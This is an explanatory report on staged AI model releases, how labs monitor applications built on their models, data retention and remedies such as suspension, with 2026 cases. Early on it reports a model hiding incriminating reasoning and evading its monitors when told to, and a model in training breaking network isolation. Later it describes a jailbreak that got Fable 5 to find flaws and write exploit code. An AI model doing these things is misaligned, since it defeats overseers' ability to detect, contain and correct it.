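OpenAI's employees then use the model for practical work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same account, explains that the model may now reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Because the model needs this access to be useful, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, controls in the surrounding software and real-time monitoring. OpenAI monitors in particular for attempts to get around security limits or send data where it should not go.

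Alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) and software controls still matter when outsiders get the model. OpenAI has monitored its models in most internal and external settings since the July incident.

This order makes sense because each stage gives the model more access and should follow better evidence about its behaviour. But the later stages depend on monitoring that may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI told it to. It broke safety rules less often overall, so users were not necessarily worse off. Still, an internal stage that reveals no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the model has become better at hiding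 them.

### What fifty partners can find

A small preview is much better at revealing a model's faults than at revealing new ideas for using it. Suppose 50 partners each send the model 1,000 requests a day for 30 days, or 1.5 million requests in total. If a fault occurs on average once in a million requests, the chance that it occurs at least once during the preview is 1 − e^−1.5, or about 78%.

If one developer in 100,000 would think of a certain new product, the chance that at least one of the 50 partners would think of it is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50, or about 0.05%.

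| Developers admitted | Chance that the fault occurs within 30 days | Chance that somebody thinks of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 0.05% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A longer preview would help the lab find the fault, because the partners would keep sending requests. It would be much less help in finding the product, because the lab would still have the same 50 partners. The lab would need about 69,000 developers to have a 50% chance of seeing the product.

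In some ways, these invented numbers overstate the preview's chance of revealing a fault, because somebody has to notice the fault when it occurs, and it has to occur in the kind of work the partners do. The calculation also treats developers as a random sample, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because they all had important software to protect. Fifty security teams are unlikely to try uses unrelated to security, such as a dating site for agents. The GPT-3 waiting list admitted a more mixed group, and within a month its members were producing legal prose, film stories and colour scales for emoji.

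Staged release also keeps the lab from seeing what developers would build with the capabilities it withholds. Blocked requests give the lab some idea of the demand. If Fable 5 keeps handing over beekeepers' questions about pesticides, Anthropic could learn that its chemistry filter affects beekeeping software. But developers who are blocked often will probably stop trying or switch to another model, and the lab will then see fewer such requests.

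A preview can limit harm even if the lab learns nothing from it, because a dangerous product can spread only among people who have access. Widening access slowly also gives the lab time to react. In the example, if the lab increased the number of developers tenfold at each step, the new product would most likely appear as access grew from 50,000 to 500,000 developers. The lab could then stop expanding access, although a product that spread like Moltbook could reach a very large audience before the lab responded.

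### Cases in which a stage changed a decision

There are few clear public examples, and most of the recent ones come from inside OpenAI. The company delayed Astra's release because of its evaluations of the model. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. On September 20, a model in training got past its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome.

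All these decisions came before outside developers could build on the models. They concerned what a model could do or how it behaved, and none was a response to an unexpected application. They show that internal stages can have consequences, but they are not evidence that previews with outside partners do.

The older examples are better for outside stages. The Cornell ratings made OpenAI more willing to release the largest GPT-2 model. The pilot study of long texts with GPT-3 customers, described earlier, changed the company's view of its limits on output length. In both cases OpenAI had a specific question, ran a test and explained how the answer affected its thinking. Both answers supported fewer restrictions, so they don't show that OpenAI would have accepted a result that supported stopping.

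Glasswing changed how Anthropic supported its partners, but the company has not linked its decision to launch Fable 5 to any particular finding by those partners. The earlier steps also did not prevent the US government from forcing Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, although the government had reportedly raised no objection before the launch.

Labs may well correct many problems during previews without announcing them, since neither the lab nor the partner that reported a bug has much reason to write about the fix. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that previews fail, but it means outsiders have to take most of the previews' value on trust.

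### Delay for honest builders

Waiting has drawbacks even when the lab is right to wait. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that the limits would block some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own security.

A lab can answer that holding back one capability affects most developers very little. A developer building a Portuguese tutor does not need a model that can break into browsers. The delays of 2026 were also fairly short. Astra arrived less than four weeks after OpenAI announced it was slowing down, whereas some GPT-3 developers could have waited more than a year.

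Staged release works less well for security. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while its programme was growing to about 200. A small hospital still waiting for access may be running software with a flaw that the model could have found. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues for "controlled acceleration", which means getting these tools to trusted defenders quickly while keeping the means to stop misuse. That is a reasonable aim, but it depends on how quickly a lab can vet people, and small organisations are likely to find the process hardest.

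### Advantages for the chosen partners

Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which were already strong competitors. They received a share of the credits and early access to a model that was also better at ordinary programming, which could add to their advantage. This concern is greater with the GPT-5.6 preview because the public could not see which companies had a head start.

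For security work, Anthropic's choice to begin Glasswing with the companies that maintain widely used operating systems and browsers is defensible, because a flaw in such software can hurt millions of people. This argument does not justify giving the same companies a lead in building commercial products.

A lab releasing an ordinary model in stages could vet the developers on its waiting list and then admit some of them by lottery. This would be fairer, and the lab would learn more, because the rule of three and similar estimates require a random sample. A lottery would suit Mythos less well, because a lab has good reason to start with the most important software.

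### A government that picks the customers

In June, Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI said this level of government involvement should not become a permanent standard and could keep useful tools from developers, businesses and partners abroad.

The government has some claim to be involved. It may know about threats that a lab cannot see, and a lab has a commercial interest in which customers it chooses. An official could prevent harm by pointing out that a proposed partner has poor security or links to a hostile state.

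Approving each customer without public criteria is harder to defend. A rejected company cannot tell whether officials had a security concern or simply disliked it, and it may have no way to appeal. The US government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so its treatment of the two labs was bound to look political even if it wasn't. Published criteria, a deadline and written reasons would remove much of this problem, though foreign developers would still depend on a government they do not elect.

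### Rivals and open weights

Delaying a model's release may seem pointless if another group is about to release the same thing. Two Brown University graduates published their own version of the largest GPT-2 in August 2019, months before OpenAI released the original. In June 2026, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

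A delay of that length can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing flaws. Once a partner has repaired a flaw, attackers who later get similar models can't exploit it, at least on systems that have installed the update. The slow pace of patching therefore matters a great deal for Glasswing, because the delay would achieve little if ten thousand known flaws were still unfixed when rivals caught up.

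There is less reason to delay a release once a comparable model is available without restrictions. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is realistic, but it means the least careful lab can influence the safeguards at other labs.

Competition has less effect on what a lab can learn about unforeseen uses. When a rival releases a similar model first, outside developers start building with it at once, and much of what they make is public. The program OpenClaw works with models from several labs, so any of those labs could have watched how people used it before making a stronger model available to it.

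## What can the lab see of the applications built on its model?

Once an application is running, the lab can see which account sent a request, what the request contained and what the model answered. It has to infer everything else, mostly with software, because no team could read a hundred million requests a day.

### Who holds the account

The lab knows from the account who is paying. Customers who want special terms have to reveal more about themselves. For example, OpenAI approves each organisation before granting it zero data retention, and Anthropic screens those that want its Mythos models. But the account belongs to the developer, so it does not identify the end users. OpenAI advises developers to make users log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. A bank can do this easily, but a veterinary clinic would lose visitors if it asked pet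 owners for a passport.

A thorough check at sign-up can correctly identify the account holder, but it does not establish who sends the requests later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions recent misuse by people who had stolen companies' credentials.

### Classifiers and the problem of false alarms

A classifier here is a program that estimates whether a request or an answer breaks a rule. Some automatic checks are very simple. A blocklist searches for particular words, and hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI lists both among its guardrails, along with reasoning models, which can take context into account. Context matters because programmers, for example, often write about killing a process, and a blocklist containing "kill" would block those requests.

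For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an end user's request looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs further checks, so the user gets the answer late or not at all.

Rare violations make even a very good classifier hard to use. Suppose one request in 100,000 breaks a rule, and a classifier catches 99% of the violations while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. (These numbers are invented.) In a day with 100 million requests, the lab gets:

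| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless requests | 99,999,000 | About 100,000 |

Only about 1% of flagged requests are real violations. If a person spent a minute reviewing each flag, the lab would need about 210 people working eight hours a day. If the lab automatically blocked every flagged request instead, it would refuse 100,000 harmless ones a day.

The lab can run a slower, more careful check on only the flagged requests. If that check kept 99% of the violations and 1% of the false alarms, about 980 violations and 1,000 false alarms would remain, which is much more manageable. In practice the second check would probably do worse, because different models may well flag the same harmless requests.

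### Telling end users apart

Safety identifiers let OpenAI block a single end user when it is highly confident that this person has broken its rules. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistakes are hard to correct.

The system depends heavily on the developer, who has to send the code with every request, including requests to OpenAI's other interfaces, such as the one for images. A blocked person who opens a new account with the developer will normally get a new code, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this.

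### Judging accounts instead of requests

False alarms become less of a problem when the lab counts flags by account. Suppose the 100 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and 50 of these accounts send all the violations, 20 each. An ordinary account will get one false flag a day on average, so the lab investigates any account with at least ten flags in a day.

If the false flags occur independently, the chance that an ordinary account gets ten or more in a day is about

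1 − Σ e⁻¹/k!, with k running from 0 to 9,

or one in nine million. The lab would wrongly investigate an innocent account about once every three months. It would also find practically all of the 50 guilty accounts on the first day, because the classifier catches nearly all of their 20 violations.

But false flags cluster in particular accounts. A pet-poisoning helpline might send 1,000 questions about toxic doses a day, and if the classifier misreads 2% of them, it gets 20 false flags a day, as many as each guilty account. The rule also misses an account that commits one serious violation and then stops. Counting flags by account therefore works best for finding repeated misuse, and somebody still has to check what the account is doing.

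End-user identifiers can help the lab find one person misusing a large application. Suppose an application sends 100,000 requests a day for 20,000 end users, and one of those users sends 20 violations. The application will have about 120 flags instead of the usual 100, an increase that hardly stands out. With identifiers, the lab can see that one person has about 20 flags and almost nobody else has more than one.

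Similarly, an organisation that repeatedly sends OpenAI high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Looking at an account's messages together can also help when each one looks harmless on its own, as with AkiraBot's advertisements.

### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

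All these methods require the lab to decide beforehand what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find out how people were using its models without specifying the uses in advance.

Clio takes a sample of conversations and records several attributes of each, called facets. Ordinary software can compute some facets, such as the number of messages. For others, such as the task the user wanted done, a language model reads the conversation and writes a short description, with instructions to leave out private details. If a man writes that Biscuit, his nine-year-old beagle in Leeds, has eaten a bar of dark chocolate, the description might be "find out whether a dog needs treatment after eating chocolate".

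Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Claude reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. Finally, Clio groups the clusters, which may number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to dark comedies, or look for the fastest-growing clusters, without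 reading anyone's conversations.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which often wander between subjects. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Clio produced no clusters with private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a lab with 100 million conversations a day would pay about $49,000 a day to analyse them all. Analysing a sample would cost much less and still show the common patterns.

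### What Clio found

A spam classifier will not reveal that people have started letting AI agents run their dating profiles, because it was built to detect only spam. Clio would group such requests together if there were enough of them, then name the group. This makes it much better suited to finding uses that nobody listed in advance.

For enforcement, Anthropic needs to know who is responsible. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company has a separate version of Clio for this, and that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to accounts. This version has no minimum cluster size or final privacy check. Anthropic also runs it on some API traffic, but not on traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

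On Anthropic's chat product, the safety version revealed a network of automated accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke a rule. It also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic's staff investigated and removed the accounts.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff had tried to map the risks but knew they could not foresee them all, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this feature. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped them refine their safeguards and act against some accounts. Their published examples are good evidence that Clio can find coordination among accounts, but weaker evidence that it can find unforeseen kinds of use, because they do not name a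 use or harm that surprised them.

Clio can also expose a classifier's mistakes. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.71 between a cluster's average rating and the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. Some of the disagreements were classifier errors. The classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when the user asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Claude's ratings can be wrong too, so each disagreement has to be checked to find out which system made the error.

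Clio can miss a single catastrophic request, because one request won't form a cluster, and it may put a very unusual application in a group with a vague label. People can also disguise what they are doing, so there may be misuse even when no cluster looks suspicious.

### Outside researchers and Anthropic Insights

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies with it. The researchers came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves, so this use appears to have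 been underestimated.

The pilot also showed how much the results depend on the question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. In a hypothetical example, researchers ask about each user's attitude to running, and Claude concludes that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. To avoid forced answers, it recommends offering Claude an option such as "nothing notable".

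Privacy is also in dispute. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and could not. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. They doubt that its layers of protection are enough and argue that such systems need formal guarantees of privacy.

### What stays out of sight

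The lab does not see the application's screen. Suppose two vet clinics send identical requests. One shows the model's answer under the words "Draft, a vet will check this", and the other shows it as a message from Dr. Harris. The second clinic is misleading its customers, but the lab may not be able to tell from the API traffic. The developer's purpose may be just as hard to recognise, as with the fake job applicants described earlier.

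The lab's records also don't show how the applications affect people. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio analyses conversations, not what happens as a result of them. If the model tells the beagle's owner to wait until morning, the lab has a record of the advice but not of how the dog fared overnight. A follow-up question would help, but many applications never send one.

Some traffic reaches the model through another company. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the records that Anthropic requires for its strongest models stay with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If a routing service sends many developers' requests through one account, the lab cannot easily tell which developer sent which request unless the service passes identifiers along.

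If a developer splits a job among models from several labs, even a perfect monitoring system at one lab would show only the part done by that lab's model. A program might use one lab's model to collect names, another's to write messages and an open-weight model to answer the replies, and each task would look fairly ordinary on its own.

### How long labs keep the records

Zero data retention leaves the automatic checks running but limits what they can detect. OpenAI says the safety systems it already used for these customers judge each interaction separately. Connecting a request to an earlier one requires a stored record of the earlier one.

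In June 2026, Anthropic decided to keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, even for customers who use other Claude models with zero retention. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The rule applies on every cloud platform that offers them.

In August, OpenAI instead announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention in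 their internal business applications.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | Who can review them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API terms | At OpenAI for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not kept after processing | Nobody at OpenAI |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer, while OpenAI receives the type and severity of a risk |
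| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos by default | At Anthropic or a cloud company for at least 30 days | Automated systems, and approved staff in cases such as a safety flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |

The two labs differ less than their announcements suggest. OpenAI can exclude particular customers from zero retention on particular models after telling them in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. It can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

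### Monitoring against confidentiality

The labs agree that they can miss misuse if they examine each request separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI manager gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question alone could come from a security consultant. Anthropic adds that some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier may catch most of them, but it cannot detect a campaign without a record of earlier requests.

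Customers have serious reasons to object to the lab storing their data. A law firm handles privileged documents, and a drug company handles safety reports that only certain people may read. Businesses told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they might have to notify all their customers and update contracts. Any store of sensitive text can also leak or attract thieves, however carefully the lab limits access.

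Anthropic admitted in a risk report that mandatory retention would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Its safety argument is somewhat more credible because the rule was likely to drive customers away. OpenAI's promise of privacy is also a selling point, so it shouldn't count as evidence that OpenAI's detection works equally well.

Keeping the records with the customer solves much of the confidentiality problem. It works best against rogue employees, stolen passwords and misbehaving agents, because the customer wants to stop these too. Under Anthropic's new system, warnings go directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them. If the customer is the one breaking the rules, warning its security department may achieve very little. OpenAI's system seems better suited to that case, because OpenAI itself receives a limited signal and can decide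 whether to act.

Neither arrangement gives the lab much information about new uses. A signal such as "cyber risk, high severity" is useful only for dangers that already have a category. If a hospital invents an unusual but safe application, the lab will probably not hear about it, because the hospital is paying for privacy. A harmful application that nobody had thought to define a category for could also go unnoticed. The customers with the strictest privacy terms include large banks and hospitals, whose applications may matter more than their share of the traffic suggests.

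### What the public can learn

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that labs face competitive pressure to keep usage data private, because it could reveal their customers to rivals. Outside researchers can use what a lab chooses to publish, or study public collections of chats that contain more casual use than ordinary traffic. Anthropic's pilot improves on both, since the researchers in it chose their own questions and may publish results that embarrass the company. Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed, mainly to hide how people had got around its safeguards, and published the rest.

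But the pilot covered no API customers, so it adds nothing about downstream applications. The *Economic Index* provides shares of tasks for these applications, and OpenAI's threat reports provide selected cases of misuse. Neither source shows how many separate applications exist or how many are banned. Without naming any customer, a lab could publish the share of its API traffic that it can examine across requests and the share of investigated accounts that turned out to be innocent. Those figures would make it much easier to judge how much its monitoring can find.

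## What can and must the lab do when an application causes harm?

A lab that discovers a harmful application can do anything from emailing the developer to switching off the model. The stronger measures work even if the developer won't cooperate, but they affect more people who did nothing wrong. The lab's legal duties are limited, mostly to informing developers about the model and reporting serious harm to regulators.

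O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give the fullest plan for such cases in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that some dangers will appear only after release, so a lab should decide beforehand what triggers a response, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. The five kinds of response are restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. The plan works only for models behind an interface. It was designed for catastrophes, but a lab can use most of the same tools against spam or an unsafe toy.

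### The remedies, from mild to severe

| Remedy | How fast it works | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer | Often days, and only if the developer acts | Almost nobody |
| Block one end user | At once, if the developer sends safety identifiers | Anyone the lab blocks by mistake |
| Lower the limits on use | At once | Honest customers who send many requests |
| Suspend the application | At once | All of its end users |
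| Change the model or its filters | Days or weeks, if the lab has to train and test something | Every application on the model |
| Withdraw the model | Within hours | Every application on the model and everyone who relies on one |

These are times after the lab has made its decision. Finding the problem can take much longer, as it did with AkiraBot.

A warning is best for honest mistakes. If the vet clinic's program starts recommending doses of painkillers, the firm that wrote it can probably correct the instructions in an afternoon, and it knows the product better than the lab does. A warning to a spammer only gives him time to open another account.

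Limiting how many requests customers can send per hour can contain a new use while the lab investigates. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a lab raises this limit. Programs that let a model work through many steps by itself become practical, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists discover that somebody is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The lab restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous, such as emergency services. The case resembles OpenClaw, which appeared two years later, because in both people found new uses for a model that had not changed. Lower limits do little, though, to stop a person who needs only one dangerous answer.

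Automatic responses are faster than human ones, which matters when software fails quickly. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But an automatic trigger needs a good signal, and user complaints are a particularly poor one for an API. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions, and the lab's system cuts off most customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Only a tenth of the bad answers reach a person, because programs process the rest. Even if every person who saw a bad answer complained, 30% of all answers would have to be bad before complaints reached 3%.

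Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop the line. In their example, the night team shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. They recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown, because staff would learn to ignore the system if false alarms were frequent.

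### Withdrawal with six months' notice

Even a planned withdrawal costs developers money. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on December 11. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI does not redirect requests to a newer model, so a program that still calls GPT-5 after that date gets an error.

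Most developers only need to change the model's name in their code, though some settings also differ. The price can change a great deal. An application that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million back costs $65 a month at the old prices. The same work would cost $200 with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement, or $20 with GPT-6 Luna, if its answers are good enough. The developer has to test both to find out, and six months is a reasonable time for that.

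A lab that withdraws a model for safety reasons may not be able to give notice. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want labs and developers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. They also want contracts to allow sudden restrictions and exempt these from uptime guarantees, so that a lab is not pressured to restore a dangerous model early. These clauses protect the lab more than the clinic, whose text box will still stop working if its developer never built the fallback.

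### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a government order to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

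That day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

In O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, restricting a group of users is a much milder step than a shutdown. Here the restriction turned into a shutdown because the lab did not know enough about its users. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that the users of downstream applications are especially hard to identify. Safety identifiers would not have helped, since a scrambled username does not reveal nationality. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude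 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish nationality.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had strong reasons to want the model back. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders cannot weigh the two positions properly.

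Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested letting approved customers keep access when everyone else loses it. Anthropic's approved partners instead lost access along with everyone else, but they got it back first.

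Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. But it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so honest programmers face more interruptions because of a technique that Anthropic considered minor.

The suspension is weaker evidence of how much developers depend on a model than its scale suggests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days. Few developers could have built a business on it by then, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. O'Brien and colleagues similarly noted that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. Nobody has yet withdrawn a leading model overnight after a year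 of commercial use.

Anthropic shut Fable down to comply with a legal order that it disagreed with. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would benefit both Anthropic and developers, who cannot plan for an order with no published standard.

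The company has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended agreeing on such thresholds before an incident. The government lifted the ban after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter from the commerce secretary. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from the Financial Times.

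### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several labs. SpaceX, which also owns the AI lab xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12, giving the longest notice its contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models before then.

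OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, but did not accuse Cursor of causing harm. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. OpenAI added that its coming model, Astra, gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used its technology.

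OpenAI gave distrust over contracts as its main reason and safety as a supporting one. It also had a legal reason to act when it did, because it could cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the analyst firm IDC, argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Contracts, safety, legal timing and commercial advantage could all have played a part, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't show how much each one mattered.

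Cursor was well placed to survive the loss. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Truell still complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". The loss would have done much more harm to a small developer who had built everything around one lab's model.

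The cutoff would also have left a large gap, since programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI or the cloud company would have had an account for each customer, which might have made individual misuse easier to stop. But the code and answers would still have passed through software that SpaceX owned.

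The cutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without naming a new cutoff date. On December 2, it announced a new agreement (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gets the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

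OpenAI has not published those protections. The threat of a cutoff may have won OpenAI better terms, in which case a severe remedy worked. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays other explanations from TechCrunch, such as OpenAI's wish to raise its revenue before going public, but notes that they are unconfirmed. O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that lost revenue and rival labs would make companies reluctant to restrict access. The reversal fits that prediction, but it fits a successful negotiation equally well. Any developer who switched models in October because of the deadline did so unnecessarily.

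### Limits on OpenClaw and similar agents

A lab can restrict a kind of program without judging any particular application harmful. In April 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw and similar programs on ordinary Claude subscriptions. Customers could still connect Claude to these programs if they paid based on usage.

The reported reason was the load on Anthropic's systems. A flat-price subscription suits a person who types a few questions a day, but OpenClaw wakes up 48 times a day by default. If it reads 10,000 tokens each time, the wake-ups alone would cost about $29 a month at $2 per million input tokens, the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

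The change resembles the frequency limits in O'Brien and colleagues' list, but it was a commercial decision. It may have made OpenClaw safer by accident, since people who pay for every request have a reason to turn off agents they no longer watch. It also hit hobbyists harder than fraudsters, who can pass the cost on to their victims.

### What usage policies require of developers

A usage policy sets out in advance what can lead a lab to cut off a developer's access. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans uses such as fraud and weapons development. It also forbids tailored medical or legal advice without the involvement of a suitable licensed professional, and automated decisions in sensitive areas such as employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 has similar rules for consumer applications in areas such as law, healthcare and finance. A qualified person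 must review the model's output before it reaches the consumer, and the developer must disclose that AI helped to produce it.

Under these policies, the lab runs its own filters and punishes violations, while the developer arranges any human review. This makes sense because the lab can't check whether a doctor at a clinic has read an answer. But the lab then has to trust the developer's word that human review, the most important safeguard, is taking place.

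Critics object that outside applications can face weaker safety requirements than the labs' own products. Products for children are the clearest example. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, but it has allowed other organisations to build products for minors on its API if they add safeguards. OpenAI has given ChatGPT parental controls, but a parent who buys a talking toy gets only the controls that the toy company built, which were poor in the case of FoloToy's bear, described earlier.

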